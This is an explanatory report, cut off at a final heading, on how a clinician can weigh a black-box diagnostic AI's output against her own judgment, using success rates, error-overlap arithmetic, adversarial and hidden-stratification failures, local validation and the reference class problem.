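# Judging a black-box medical AI's output beyond its overall success rate

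## What kind of evidence is a black-box output backed by a success rate?

Medical AI here means software that takes in data about a patient, such as a photograph of a mole or a chest X-ray, and returns a diagnosis, a risk figure or a recommended treatment. Developers build most of it by machine learning. They feed a program many past cases with known answers, and the program adjusts its internal settings until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. Those settings do not translate into the terms doctors use to reason. A clinician using such a system usually receives an output and a figure for how often the system has been right, and she has to decide how much weight to give the two together for a particular patient.

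Suppose a dermatologist examines a dark spot on a patient's heel and judges it benign. The clinic's AI system receives a photograph of the same spot and returns "melanoma", a skin cancer that can kill if found late. If a colleague had disagreed with her, she could have shown him the pattern in the lesion that convinced her and asked what he saw in it. The system gives her only the one word. Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024), in *Percentages and reasons*, use a melanoma case of this kind to develop an earlier argument by Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens. They compare the system to a physician who makes a diagnosis and refuses to give reasons. They argue that two equals cannot rationally resolve a disagreement if one of them is such a physician.

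The system is a black box because its clinical user cannot follow how it gets from input to output. One cause is complexity. A large neural network, the type of program behind most image recognition, performs so many small calculations that even its makers may be unable to reconstruct how it reached a given result. Another cause is trade secrecy, since a manufacturer can sell a fairly simple formula while keeping it confidential. Disclosure would remove the secrecy but not the complexity. An explanation that an engineer could work out in a laboratory does not help the dermatologist, so Herrmann and colleagues call a system explainable only if its ordinary end user can understand how it arrived at its result in the given case.

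In practice, the output can be very simple. *Redefining intelligence*, a study of how healthcare staff work with algorithms, describes a visit to a Dutch dermatologist whose screen showed a large photograph of a mole with a low risk percentage in small figures beside it. He had already recognised the mole as harmless and took the figure as confirmation. Such agreement poses no difficulty, but the question of how much the figure is worth as evidence becomes pressing when it contradicts the doctor.

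### What a success rate counts

An overall success rate is the share of all past test cases that the system got right. In an invented test, a system diagnoses 1,000 skin lesions, and a laboratory examines tissue from each to establish the true diagnosis.

| | Truly melanoma | Truly benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System output "melanoma" | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| System output "benign" | 20 | 870 | 890 |
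| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The system was right 80 + 870 = 950 times out of 1,000, so its overall success rate, which statisticians call accuracy, is 95%. Its sensitivity, the share of melanomas it caught, is 80% (80 of 100). Its specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly labelled benign, is about 97% (870 of 900). Despite its 95% accuracy, the system missed 20 cancers. A program that labelled every lesion benign would be 90% accurate on this test, with a sensitivity of zero.

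None of these figures is the probability that the patient with the dark heel has melanoma. The closest is in the top row of the table, where 80 of the 110 lesions that the system labelled "melanoma" were melanomas, or 73%. But that figure comes from a thousand other lesions, and it applies to the heel only if the heel resembles them in the respects that affect the system.

Distribution shift is a relevant difference between the cases a system is used on and those it was trained on. The patients may differ, but so may the camera, the lighting or the contrast medium used in a scan. Because people usually cope well with such changes, a dermatologist may see nothing unusual in a photograph that is very unlike the system's training data. Herrmann and colleagues add that she has never seen those data, so she cannot compare the photograph with them. Health Education England's *Aspects of clinical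 reasoning and decision making* calls this weakness brittleness and warns that an algorithm's performance tends to fall rapidly at the edges of its scope. According to the same guidance, the likelihood of error in ordinary test results is largely constant across broad categories of patients and varies with known factors such as demographics. With AI, the factors may be more complex and are often unknown.

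### Seeing rain and hearing about it

Philosophers distinguish first-order from higher-order evidence, which helps describe what the dermatologist has on each side. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with rain. If I perceive that it is raining, I have first-order evidence, which bears directly on whether it is raining. If a friend tells me that it has rained, I have higher-order evidence, which is evidence that further evidence exists, in this case whatever my friend saw. If I believe him, I assume he could not have made his report without that further evidence, but he has not given it to me.

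The dermatologist's first-order evidence includes the pattern of the lesion, the patient's account of how long it has been there, earlier test results and whatever she found by touch. Much of this never reaches the system. Grote (2021), in *Where Algorithms and People Are Allies*, points out that in the high-profile comparisons of algorithms with specialists, which began in 2016, the specialists had to diagnose from clinical images alone, without patient records, other devices or anything the patients could have told them. The dermatologists' success rates in such studies therefore measure how well they diagnose without most of their usual evidence.

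The system's output of "melanoma" is partly like my friend's report of rain. My friend saw rain that I did not see, whereas the system had only the photograph, which the dermatologist can also look at. She lacks the system's way of assessing the photograph, so the output is evidence that the image, judged well, points to melanoma. A colleague's verdict on the same photograph, given without reasons, would be the same kind of evidence.

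One objection is that human experts are opaque too. A specialist who recognises a lesion at a glance often cannot explain how, yet other doctors act on such judgments every day. *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, an article on clinical judgment with AI, attributes the strongest form of this objection to Bearman and Ajjawi. They hold that human expertise is about as untraceable as an algorithm's judgment, and conclude that doctors in training should learn to work with opacity instead of trying to see inside the box. The article accepts their premise but rejects their conclusion for diagnosis, partly because a colleague can be questioned and is accountable for the answer.

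The reply seems right, with a qualification. The systematic review *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* notes that two physicians who disagree are trained to explain their reasoning to each other and may find each other's errors and blind spots that way. But the reasons a colleague gives may not be the ones that led him to his judgment. He may have recognised the lesion in half a second and assembled the reasons afterwards. The exchange is still worth having, because his reasons are claims about the lesion that the other physician can check. If he says that the border is irregular on the left, she can look there, however he reached that claim.

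### A narrower use of the term

Many epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief) would hesitate to call the system's output higher-order evidence, because they reserve the term for evidence about how well someone is placed to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of a pilot, Aisha, who works out from her gauges, dials and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying at an altitude where lack of oxygen impairs pilots' reasoning without their feeling it, and where they get such calculations right only half the time. The altitude is evidence about whether she has reasoned properly, not about how much fuel is in the tank. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* describes a detective who settles on a suspect and then remembers that he has not slept for days. A dermatologist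 at the end of a double shift has the same kind of reason to doubt her own diagnosis.

In Aisha's case, the gauge readings count as first-order evidence even though she may not know how a fuel gauge works. The output of a skin-cancer classifier might then count as first-order evidence too. The view that such an output is simply another test result has serious defenders and needs separate discussion. Testimony is similarly hard to classify. Whiting writes in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* that the same consideration can be both first-order and higher-order evidence. For example, a detective's assistant who says that the evidence points to the butler probably also believes that the butler did it, and so testifies indirectly to his guilt. Philosophers still dispute whether evidence that there is evidence for a claim is always evidence for the claim itself.

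In the table, a lesion from that group had a 10% chance of being melanoma before the output and a 73% chance after the output "melanoma". The output is therefore evidence about the patient in the statistical sense, even if it is called higher-order. It is also a hint that the dermatologist has misread the lesion, which is the role that interests the epistemologists. In both roles, its strength depends on the system's reliability, and it doesn't show her any feature of the lesion that she could inspect. The wider usage of Herrmann and colleagues is convenient because it marks the absence of such a feature, so this report uses "higher-order evidence" in their sense from here on.

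Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, distinguishes evidence about whether a way of responding to one's evidence is reliable from evidence about whether it is rational, a distinction that even the narrower usage tends to blur. Reliability and rationality usually coincide, but suppose an apparent crackpot sends you his predictions of the future and you believe them all for no good reason. If he turns out to be able to see the future, your opinions are reliable but irrational. A success rate is evidence about reliability. It can give a clinician good grounds for believing a system whose workings she would not recognise as reasoning, but it does not make those workings any less strange.

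### Reasons about reliability

Both first-order and higher-order evidence can be challenged. If I infer rain from a wet street, I may then learn that the fire department held a drill there. If my friend tells me it rained, someone may remind me that he lies about the weather. Herrmann and colleagues call considerations like the one about the friend "higher-order evidence addressing reasons". I will call them "reasons about reliability", meaning considerations that strengthen or weaken higher-order evidence in a given case.

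The overall success rate is such a reason. The spot on the heel has a pattern, the output "melanoma" is higher-order evidence about the spot, and the 95% supports the output. The dermatologist therefore cannot argue against the success rate by pointing to features typical of harmless lesions. Even if the features are real, the system was still right in 95% of its test cases.

She can put the 95% in context, though. If she knows that the system performs badly for people of her patient's social background, she can't apply the figure without adjustment. If the photograph is blurred, both the system's success rate and her own are weaker guides to reliability in this case. She knows a good deal more about what affects her own reliability, such as whether she is tired, whether the images look like those she is used to, and whether the case is close to the textbook. Herrmann and colleagues treat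 tiredness as a reason about her reliability, while epistemologists would count it as higher-order evidence in their own narrower sense. She mostly lacks the corresponding knowledge about the system, and her sense of which cases are hard is a poor substitute, because AI systems sometimes fail on cases that look easy to people.

According to Herrmann and colleagues, one reason about reliability, which they call an invalidating reason, can cancel an output altogether. Only the physician examines the patient, and she can notice a smell, a change in the colour of the skin or the whites of the eyes, sweating, an odd movement or a lump. When her diagnosis depends on such a finding and she knows the system never received it, the overall success rate may become irrelevant to the case. Suppose the dermatologist pares the surface of the heel with a blade and the dark colour comes away with the dead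 skin, as dried blood would. The photograph given to the system showed no sign of this.

An image classifier never receives examination findings, and it reached its 95% success rate on the thousand test cases without them. The fact that it did not examine the patient is therefore no reason to lower that figure. An examination justifies a lower figure only if the finding itself gives a reason to doubt the output.

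Some arithmetic on the invented numbers makes this clearer. Among the test lesions the odds of melanoma were 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. The output "melanoma" turns up in 80% of melanomas and in 3.3% of benign lesions, so it is 24 times as likely with a melanoma, and it multiplies the odds by 24:

(1/9) × 24 ≈ 2.67, a probability of 73%.

Now suppose pigment that comes away under the blade is 100 times as common in benign spots as in melanomas. The odds fall to 2.67/100, or about 0.027, a probability below 3%. (This calculation assumes that the finding and the output vary independently among lesions with the same true diagnosis.) The output still raises the odds 24-fold, but the finding lowers them 100-fold. If the finding were only five times as common in benign spots, the probability would still be about 35%, and no dermatologist should send that patient home. The stronger the evidence from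 a finding the system never saw, the more reason there is to set the output aside.

Clinicians rarely have such numbers for what they see and feel, and the calculation is only as good as the assumption that the test lesions resemble the patient's. But the example shows how a clinician might have a better reason to trust or distrust an output than the success rate over all past cases.

### Three questions for any alternative

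Developers, regulators and philosophers have proposed many ways to supplement or replace the overall success rate, from narrower statistics to written rationales. Three questions serve as a working test for comparing these proposals. Neither Herrmann and colleagues nor the epistemologists above suggest this test.

1. Does it concern this case? A figure for all lesions does not, except by way of the assumption that the heel is like the rest.
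2. Does it bear on the patient's condition, or only on the system's reliability? A warning that the photograph came from an unfamiliar camera concerns this very case and leaves the dermatologist knowing nothing new about the spot. She has learned to lean on the output less.
3. Can the clinician check it without trusting the system? If the output came with the remark "irregular border", she could look at the border. If it came with a statement that the system is 99% sure, she would need some further ground for believing the 99%.

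The overall success rate describes the system's results on a thousand earlier lesions, so it is evidence only of the system's reliability. The dermatologist cannot check it during a consultation, but her hospital could by running the system on its own past cases with known diagnoses, which requires no trust in the system. By contrast, the colour that came away under the blade is evidence about this patient's heel, and she observed it herself.

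## What can overall success rates settle when clinician and AI disagree?

The dermatologist has called the spot on the heel benign, and the system has returned "melanoma". Suppose she knows her own overall success rate as well as the system's, which few clinicians do. She could then compare the two figures and side with the higher one. Herrmann and colleagues argue that this does not work in the situation that matters most. They distinguish four situations:

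- The system is right less often than the clinician. Her record is better and the only reasons on offer are hers, so she can keep her diagnosis.
- The system is right equally often. The two records seem to cancel out. She should perhaps look at the lesion again, and if nothing new turns up she may stand by her diagnosis.
- The system is right more often. Her reasons favour one diagnosis and the comparison of records favours the other.
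- The system is always right, and she should follow it.

Herrmann and colleagues take as their default the case in which the system is more accurate than the clinician, because high success rates are a main reason for the interest in medical AI. This is also the only one of the four situations in which they find no rational way to resolve the disagreement. They argue from two asymmetries. The first asymmetry is that the clinician knows the reasons for her own diagnosis but gets none for the system's output, and they hold that an output without reasons cannot be weighed against reasons. She can therefore compare only the two success rates. The second asymmetry is that she can put her own rate in context but not the system's.

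Both steps are open to challenge.

### Can reasons be weighed against a track record?

Herrmann and colleagues take the distinction between first-order and higher-order evidence from the philosopher Thomas Kelly's chapter *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010). Kelly asks what two people should believe when they disagree despite having seen the same evidence and being equally good at judging it. Some philosophers answer that they should split the difference, which is called the equal weight view. This view has some obvious appeal. If two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, I shouldn't trust the 68 more just because that thermometer is mine.

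Kelly thinks the equal weight view fails when people have a substantial body of evidence, because once they have compared opinions, the view makes that evidence irrelevant. He finds it implausible that a juror who has read the evidence correctly should revise her opinion as much as one who has badly misread it. On his "total evidence view", what it is reasonable to believe depends on both the original evidence and how other people judged it. He imagines a mathematician who shows her colleagues a sound proof of a conjecture, which they all declare unsound. A sound proof is about as strong as evidence gets, but she should still become less certain, because it would be unreasonable to rule out that the mistake is hers.

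So Kelly combines two kinds of evidence that Herrmann and colleagues say cannot be weighed together. He explains that this is possible because a reliable prediction is itself evidence. If a forecaster's predictions of rain come true 80% of the time, her prediction is evidence of rain in the same way that red litmus paper is evidence of acid. The output of a system with a known record is also evidence of this kind.

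A lesion's harmless-looking border can be evidence against the AI's output even if the system's overall success rate is accurate. Similarly, someone who sees a clear sky may sensibly leave the umbrella at home despite a forecast of rain, without disputing the forecaster's record.

Herrmann and colleagues also misreport Kelly on disagreement between people with equal records. They cite him for the claim that a person may then rationally stay with her first-order evidence. In the 2011 reprint of the chapter, Kelly rejects as "mistaken" the idea that two opposed verdicts of equal strength cancel out and leave everything as it was. They make a difference because a larger part of the total evidence now supports suspending judgment. Suppose the dermatologist is 90% confident that the spot is benign, and the evidence warrants exactly that. An equally reliable colleague who has seen the same evidence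 is 90% confident that it is melanoma. If they split the difference, she drops to 50%. On Herrmann and colleagues' reading of Kelly, she may stay at 90%. Kelly would put her somewhere in between, and only because she read the lesion correctly.

Kelly's argument offers a clinician limited guidance. He writes about equals who share all their evidence, whereas the system has the better record and has seen only the photograph. His reasoning extends naturally to unequal parties, with more weight for the more reliable verdict, but he offers no formula and denies that there is a general answer to which kind of evidence counts for more. The dermatologist also cannot be certain that she is the one who read the lesion correctly.

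Philosophers still disagree about how much each kind of evidence should count. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* replies to Kelly by defending something close to splitting the difference, and *More hope for conciliationism* describes a puzzle in which revising one's view and standing firm both seem to ignore part of one's total evidence. But even the equal weight view gives the disputants a definite answer.

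Herrmann and colleagues have a stronger case if "resolving" a disagreement means that the two sides come to agree by exchanging reasons, since a black box cannot do that. But the dermatologist has to decide what to believe about the heel, and she can do so without the system's agreement.

### What 95% and 85% imply about disagreements

Herrmann and colleagues use an example in which the AI is right in 95% of cases and the physician in 85%. They doubt that these figures are directly comparable, partly because AI systems and physicians make different mistakes. Whichever has the higher rate may still be wrong in a case that the other would have gotten right.

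Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Take 1,000 patients and a yes-or-no diagnosis, so that whenever the two disagree exactly one of them is right. The system is wrong about 50 patients and the clinician about 150. Let *c* be the number of patients whom both get wrong. Then the clinician alone is wrong about 150 − *c* patients and the system alone about 50 − *c*. They disagree about 200 − 2*c* patients, and the share of those disagreements in which the system is right is

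(150 − *c*) / (200 − 2*c*).

Nobody knows *c* without testing both on the same patients, but it must lie between 0 and 50.

| Overlap of errors | Both wrong | Disagreements | System right | Clinician right | System's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never err on the same patient | 0 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| Their errors are independent | 7.5 | 185 | 142.5 | 42.5 | 77% |
| The clinician errs whenever the system does | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

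If the errors are independent, the clinician and the system disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the system is right in 77% of those. The top row, where their mistakes differ as much as possible, is the worst case for the system, but even there it is right in three out of four disagreements. The success rates are therefore still informative when the two make different mistakes. Someone who knew only these rates and that the two disagree should favor the system's answer.

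If the clinician and the AI have equal success rates, the same method gives the AI a 50% chance of being right when they disagree, however much their errors overlap. A less accurate system also deserves some attention. One that is right in 80% of cases, against the clinician's 85%, could still be right in up to 43% of their disagreements.

But the dermatologist knows more than the two success rates. For example, she knows whether she or the system called the lesion melanoma. In the invented test described earlier, the system labelled 80 of the 100 melanomas and 30 of the 900 benign lesions "melanoma". Suppose she is right about 85% of the melanomas and 85% of the benign lesions, and that within each group her errors are independent of the system's.

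| Disagreement | Truly melanoma | Truly benign | System right |
|---|---|---|---|
| System "melanoma", dermatologist "benign" | 12 | 25.5 | 32% |
| System "benign", dermatologist "melanoma" | 17 | 130.5 | 88% |

The system is still right in 77% of the same 185 disagreements overall. When it says melanoma and the dermatologist disagrees, as with the heel, it is right only about a third of the time. The guarantee of at least 75% therefore applies only to all disagreements pooled together. The dermatologist is probably right about the spot, but she would be reckless not to investigate a 32% chance of melanoma.

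She also knows how difficult the case is for her. Suppose half of all lesions are easy for her, and she gets 99% of those right and 71% of the others. Her average is still 85%. If the system is right 95% of the time in each half, then by the same formula it is right in at most 17% of disagreements over her easy lesions and at least 85% of disagreements over her hard ones. Knowing her own strengths can therefore reverse the answer that the overall rates suggest.

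This depends on the system's success rate on the lesions she finds easy, which she does not know. If the system were right about 99.5% of them, it would be right in at least two-thirds of the disagreements over those lesions too. So the asymmetry in context is, at least in part, the lack of this figure. A hospital could estimate it by recording how sure its doctors were about each test case, much as it could measure accuracy within particular groups of patients.

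### Strange errors

Herrmann and colleagues think the dermatologist could not even make a good guess at which cases are hard for the system, because AI systems make strange errors. In their example, a system identified a dragonfly as a manhole cover and gave this answer a probability of 99%. A person sees at once that the picture shows a dragonfly, and would never have predicted the system's answer.

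Unaltered photographs can cause mistakes of this kind. MIT Technology Review's *A new set of images that fool AI could help make it* (2019) reports that Dan Hendrycks, then a PhD student at Berkeley, collected around 6,000 "natural adversarial examples", ordinary images that common recognition systems misidentify. Besides the dragonfly, they include a squirrel that such systems label a sea lion.

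The term "strange error" comes from Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), who argue in *Trustworthy AI* that such errors weaken an AI's authority in a way that counting them does not capture. They imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 judgments disagreeing with an AI that is right in 990 about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. If only the counts mattered, the AI's verdict would be better justified. To show that more than the counts matter, they borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a man called Roger sorts pictures of cubes from other pictures almost perfectly but occasionally labels a cube a hippopotamus. After one such mistake, we would doubt that he really knows what he is talking about.

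This is a fair reason to doubt that Roger understands cubes, but less clearly a reason to bet against him. His success rate already includes mistakes like the hippopotamus, provided that his testers showed him a representative set of pictures. On the figures for the oncologist and the AI, the AI would be right in at least 83% of their disagreements. The mistake matters more for pictures unlike those in the test, because if Roger does not recognise cubes the way other people do, his good record on familiar pictures is a weaker guide to how he will do on new ones.

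A yes-or-no diagnosis also hides absurd errors that people would otherwise notice. A skin-cancer system can only return "melanoma" or "benign", so an absurdly wrong "benign" looks like any other.

Some errors have causes that people cannot see. In a well-known demonstration, researchers made tiny changes to a photograph of a panda that a system had correctly identified, and the system then called it a gibbon. Hospitals do not tamper with their images like this, but Herrmann and colleagues reply by citing the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, who holds that people mostly come across such adversarial examples by coincidence, and that they are distribution shifts too small for a person to see. If he is right, an unfamiliar camera might cause the same kind of error, and the dermatologist could not find the cause by studying the photograph.

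"Imperceptible" may be slightly too strong a word, because alterations that mislead machines can also sway people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, people saw altered images very briefly and had to choose between the true label and the one the alteration pushed machines towards. They chose the wrong label more often than when the researchers flipped the same alteration upside down, which largely destroys its effect on machines. Being swayed doesn't help a clinician, who needs to notice the alteration and treat it as a reason for doubt.

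The evidence is mixed on how often medical AI makes mistakes that look strange to doctors. *Robust slice-level stroke classification in non-contrast head CT via structural consistency regularization* examines one stroke-detection system's most confident mistakes on brain scans. Most involved faint or ambiguous signs, or images that resembled another category. A radiologist would presumably find many of those scans hard too. By contrast, *Perineural invasion in solid tumors*, a review of tools that look for cancer growing along nerves, warns that AI can make errors different in kind from a pathologist's, such as mistaking smooth muscle for a nerve.

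The review adds that such errors may recur across similar cases, unlike human slips due to tiredness. A pathologist can learn to expect a recurring mistake. But the review also describes a tool that confidently labels a positive case negative, which gives the pathologist no prompt to look again.

### Can people predict the mistakes?

Two sets of experiments suggest that people are better at anticipating AI mistakes than the dragonfly example implies. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments with 1,800 online participants. The experiments used images designed to fool machines, and most asked participants to guess the machine's label for each image. In the first experiment, participants saw 48 odd patterns that a system had labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel, and chose between the system's label and a random one from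 the same set. They picked the system's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and 98% of participants did better than chance.

The result held up when the task became harder. When the alternative was the system's second choice ("pretzel" instead of "bagel"), 91% of participants still tended to prefer its first choice. With all 48 labels on the screen, 88% beat chance. With eight images that looked like coloured television static, 81% beat chance, and accuracy rose over the trials. The remaining experiments, with distorted digits, photographs altered in one corner and specially textured 3D objects, gave similar results.

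These striking numbers mostly don't show whether people can tell that a system has gone wrong, which is what the dermatologist wants to know. Zhou and Firestone's participants knew that the machine had given a surprising answer, and in seven of the eight experiments they had to work out which answer it was. Working that out is trivial when the diagnosis is yes or no.

Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023) come closer in *When will AI misclassify?*. They used unmodified photographs, such as one of a bird whose shadow led machines to label it a sundial. In the first experiment, people accurately predicted which photographs machines would and would not misclassify. Three more experiments showed that people could also predict the wrong label. In the last, people could still anticipate errors when the images appeared one at a time in a continuous stream, which is more like real work with an AI system.

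In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović and colleagues dispute the earlier findings. They report that agreement between people and machines on adversarial images was weak and varied widely between participants and images. The agreement they did find seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour, and on the limited choice of labels. When they controlled for such details, agreement fell to near chance. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. The dispute concerns images made to fool machines, so it does not directly apply to the later results with natural photographs.

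Herrmann and colleagues accept that people predicted errors in these experiments but doubt that doctors could do the same. The experimental images differed in obvious ways. Some were close-ups, some were in black and white, and a bus might appear in a car park or in a snowstorm. A machine's failure on a black-and-white close-up of bubbles in coffee foam is not very surprising. The differences between two radiological images from different devices are much harder to see. A yes-or-no output also provides less information than a label chosen from a long list.

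They put most weight on another difference, that the participants knew what they were looking at. Someone who can see a bus in a snowstorm only has to judge whether a machine would recognize it too, but the dermatologist is using the system because she may be wrong about the lesion herself.

This seems to be their best point, though it does not rule the skill out altogether. A person can notice that a photograph is odd without knowing the diagnosis, for instance because a ruler lies across the mole or the light is poor. Nartker and colleagues suggest that ordinary people can intuitively sense how hard a natural image is to classify, and dermatologists may have a similar sense for pictures of skin. The experiments did not test whether that sense would pick out the lesions that a skin-cancer system gets wrong.

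## Can performance figures be narrowed to patients like this one?

A manufacturer or hospital can report a system's success rate separately for each age group, skin type, scanner, hospital or disease subtype, even if a clinician cannot predict which patients the system will get wrong. This requires test cases with known diagnoses and a record of each case's group, but no access to the system's inner workings. A hospital can also test the system on its own patients before relying on it, which is called local validation.

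### When 95% is an average of 97% and 77%

Suppose the system with the 95% success rate is right about 97% of the patients in one group, who make up nine tenths of all patients, and about 77% of the rest. The average is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%. The clinician is right about 85% of the patients in both groups, and within each group her errors are independent of the system's. Among 20,000 patients, their disagreements then look like this:

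| Group | Patients | Disagreements | System right | Clinician right | System's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 18,000 | 3,078 | 2,619 | 459 | 85% |
| Small | 2,000 | 622 | 231 | 391 | 37% |
| All | 20,000 | 3,700 | 2,850 | 850 | 77% |

The bottom row gives the same 77% as the earlier calculation from the overall rates. A clinician who knew only those rates would side with the system in every disagreement, and she would be wrong in nearly two-thirds of the disagreements about patients from the small group. This reversal holds even if the errors aren't independent, because however much they overlap, the system is right in at least 83% of the disagreements in the large group and in less than 40% of those in the small one.

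Herrmann and colleagues conclude that a clinician who knows the system is biased against her patient's social group can no longer compare her 85% success rate with the system's 95%. That is true if she knows only that the bias exists. If someone has measured the system's success rate for that group, she can compare her 85% with that rate, 77%, instead.

She would also need her own accuracy rate for the group. The small group may consist of patients whom everyone finds difficult, and she may be right about only 70% of them. If her errors and the system's are independent, the system would then be right in 59% of their disagreements, even though this is its worst group.

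### Groups that nobody recorded

A good average can conceal a dangerous failure. In a well-known paper on this problem, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) define "hidden stratification" as the presence of unrecognised subsets of cases that may affect a system's performance. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different and have different consequences for the patient. If the test data contain only the broad label, the result mostly reflects performance on the common kinds.

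Their main example is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a system trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Many of the cases it had missed showed no chest drain, the tube doctors commonly use to treat the condition. The radiologist then sorted the test images by whether a drain was visible.

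The performance measure was the AUC, the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Four in five pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. The system therefore did best on patients whose condition a doctor had already found and treated, and much worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

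A system for finding hip fractures on X-rays detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90% of the 38 that the radiologist classed as subtle. Doctors presumably need more help with subtle fractures than with obvious ones.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the relevant subtypes in advance and label the test cases accordingly, but they may leave out the one that matters. They can also search the system's mistakes for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains. Finally, a program can cluster test cases that the system represents similarly, and a person can inspect the clusters with the most errors. In the pneumothorax images, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster. Clustering failed to separate the known subtypes in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

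Breaking results down by whatever the hospital happens to record is much easier and is the usual practice. But *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses failures caused by properties of the image signal that no clinical log contains. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also notes that clinically relevant failures do not always correspond to the information developers have. Good figures for every age group and both sexes would not have revealed the problem with the drains.

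### Local validation

Performance figures can be narrowed by hospital, which is always on record, and they can differ greatly from one hospital to another. The Epic Sepsis Model is a proprietary program, built into the electronic patient records of many US hospitals, that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, its manufacturer, reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside evaluations of the program, covering 922,754 patients, and found an average AUC of 0.65. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUCs in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

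Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This is a clear improvement, but performance still varied considerably between institutions, and many alerts were false alarms. The study recommends that hospitals validate the program on their own patients.

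A local test can also lead a hospital to have a program refitted to its own patients. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for testing medical AI before hospitals adopt it, cites a program that predicts severe bleeding after childbirth. The program's AUC fell to 0.60 in an outside test on 87,662 deliveries and recovered to 0.75 after researchers refitted it to local data. A hospital that has bought a closed product can run the test but may have to ask the manufacturer to refit the product.

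Bellibatlu and colleagues also applied their own tests to a widely used set of 99,492 diabetes records from US hospitals. They found a gap of 0.262 in AUC between demographic subgroups, which the overall AUC did not show. They note that a US federal rule now requires decision-support tools to make subgroup performance available to clinicians, so doctors may increasingly find these figures supplied with the product.

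*Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* used 328 CT scans to test a program that looks for broken neck vertebrae. The program's sensitivity was 90.3%, with no statistically significant differences between data sources, age groups or scanner manufacturers. But only 155 of the scans showed a fracture, and each age or scanner group had even fewer. With so few cases, a statistical test can easily miss a difference of several percentage points.

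### Small groups

Narrowing a figure to patients more like the current one leaves fewer patients to count. If a hospital finds 40 past cases that closely resemble the dermatologist's patient, and the system was right about 38 of them, its success rate is again 95%. But the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate given such a count, runs from 83.5% to 98.6%. The system could be almost always right about such patients, or slightly less accurate than a clinician who is right 85% of the time. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many patients.

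Sensitivity is harder still to measure, because only patients who have the disease count towards it. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compared AI with a human second reader in 45,602 women and reported results for 29 subgroups, but 25 of these contained fewer than 300 positive cases. The subgroup with images from Siemens machines had only 35 positive cases. In that subgroup, the AI arm's sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower than the human arm's, with an interval from 14.3 points lower to no difference. A radiologist with a Siemens machine can't tell from this whether she has a reason to discount the AI's output.

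Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If a system performed equally well in all 29 groups and someone tested each at the usual 5% level, one or two would on average appear different by chance. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, a study of a program that detects a scarring disease of the lungs, treats its subgroup results as exploratory partly because it did not correct for this. Still, the program found 44.6% of all cases but only 11.8% of those in patients with preserved lung function, and this result is hard to dismiss. The difference is large, and the researchers had expected it because mild or early disease is the hardest to see on a scan.

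### Which patients are "like this one"?

Even unlimited data would not settle which group to use. Suppose the skin-cancer system is right about 96% of lesions in patients over 60 and 82% of lesions on the feet. The patient with the dark spot on the heel is 68, so both figures apply, and neither group contains the other. The natural choice is to look at foot lesions in patients over 60, but if the test included only a few such lesions, the two known figures are compatible with almost any success rate on them.

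Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, illustrate it with an insurer who wants to know how likely a customer named Alice is to die within a year. No past customer is identical to Alice in every way, so he has to include people who differ from her in some respects, and his estimate depends on which differences he allows.

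Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem arises on every major interpretation of probability. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) applies this to medicine. A doctor who treats "82%" as her own degree of belief, and not as a fact about the patient, still faces the problem of deciding which facts about past patients should determine that belief.

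Medical knowledge helps in choosing which figure to use. A dermatologist knows that the skin on the sole affects how moles look there, so the figure for feet seems more relevant than the figure for age. But she is judging by which lesions are difficult for dermatologists, and the system may fail on different ones.

### Equally good systems with different outputs

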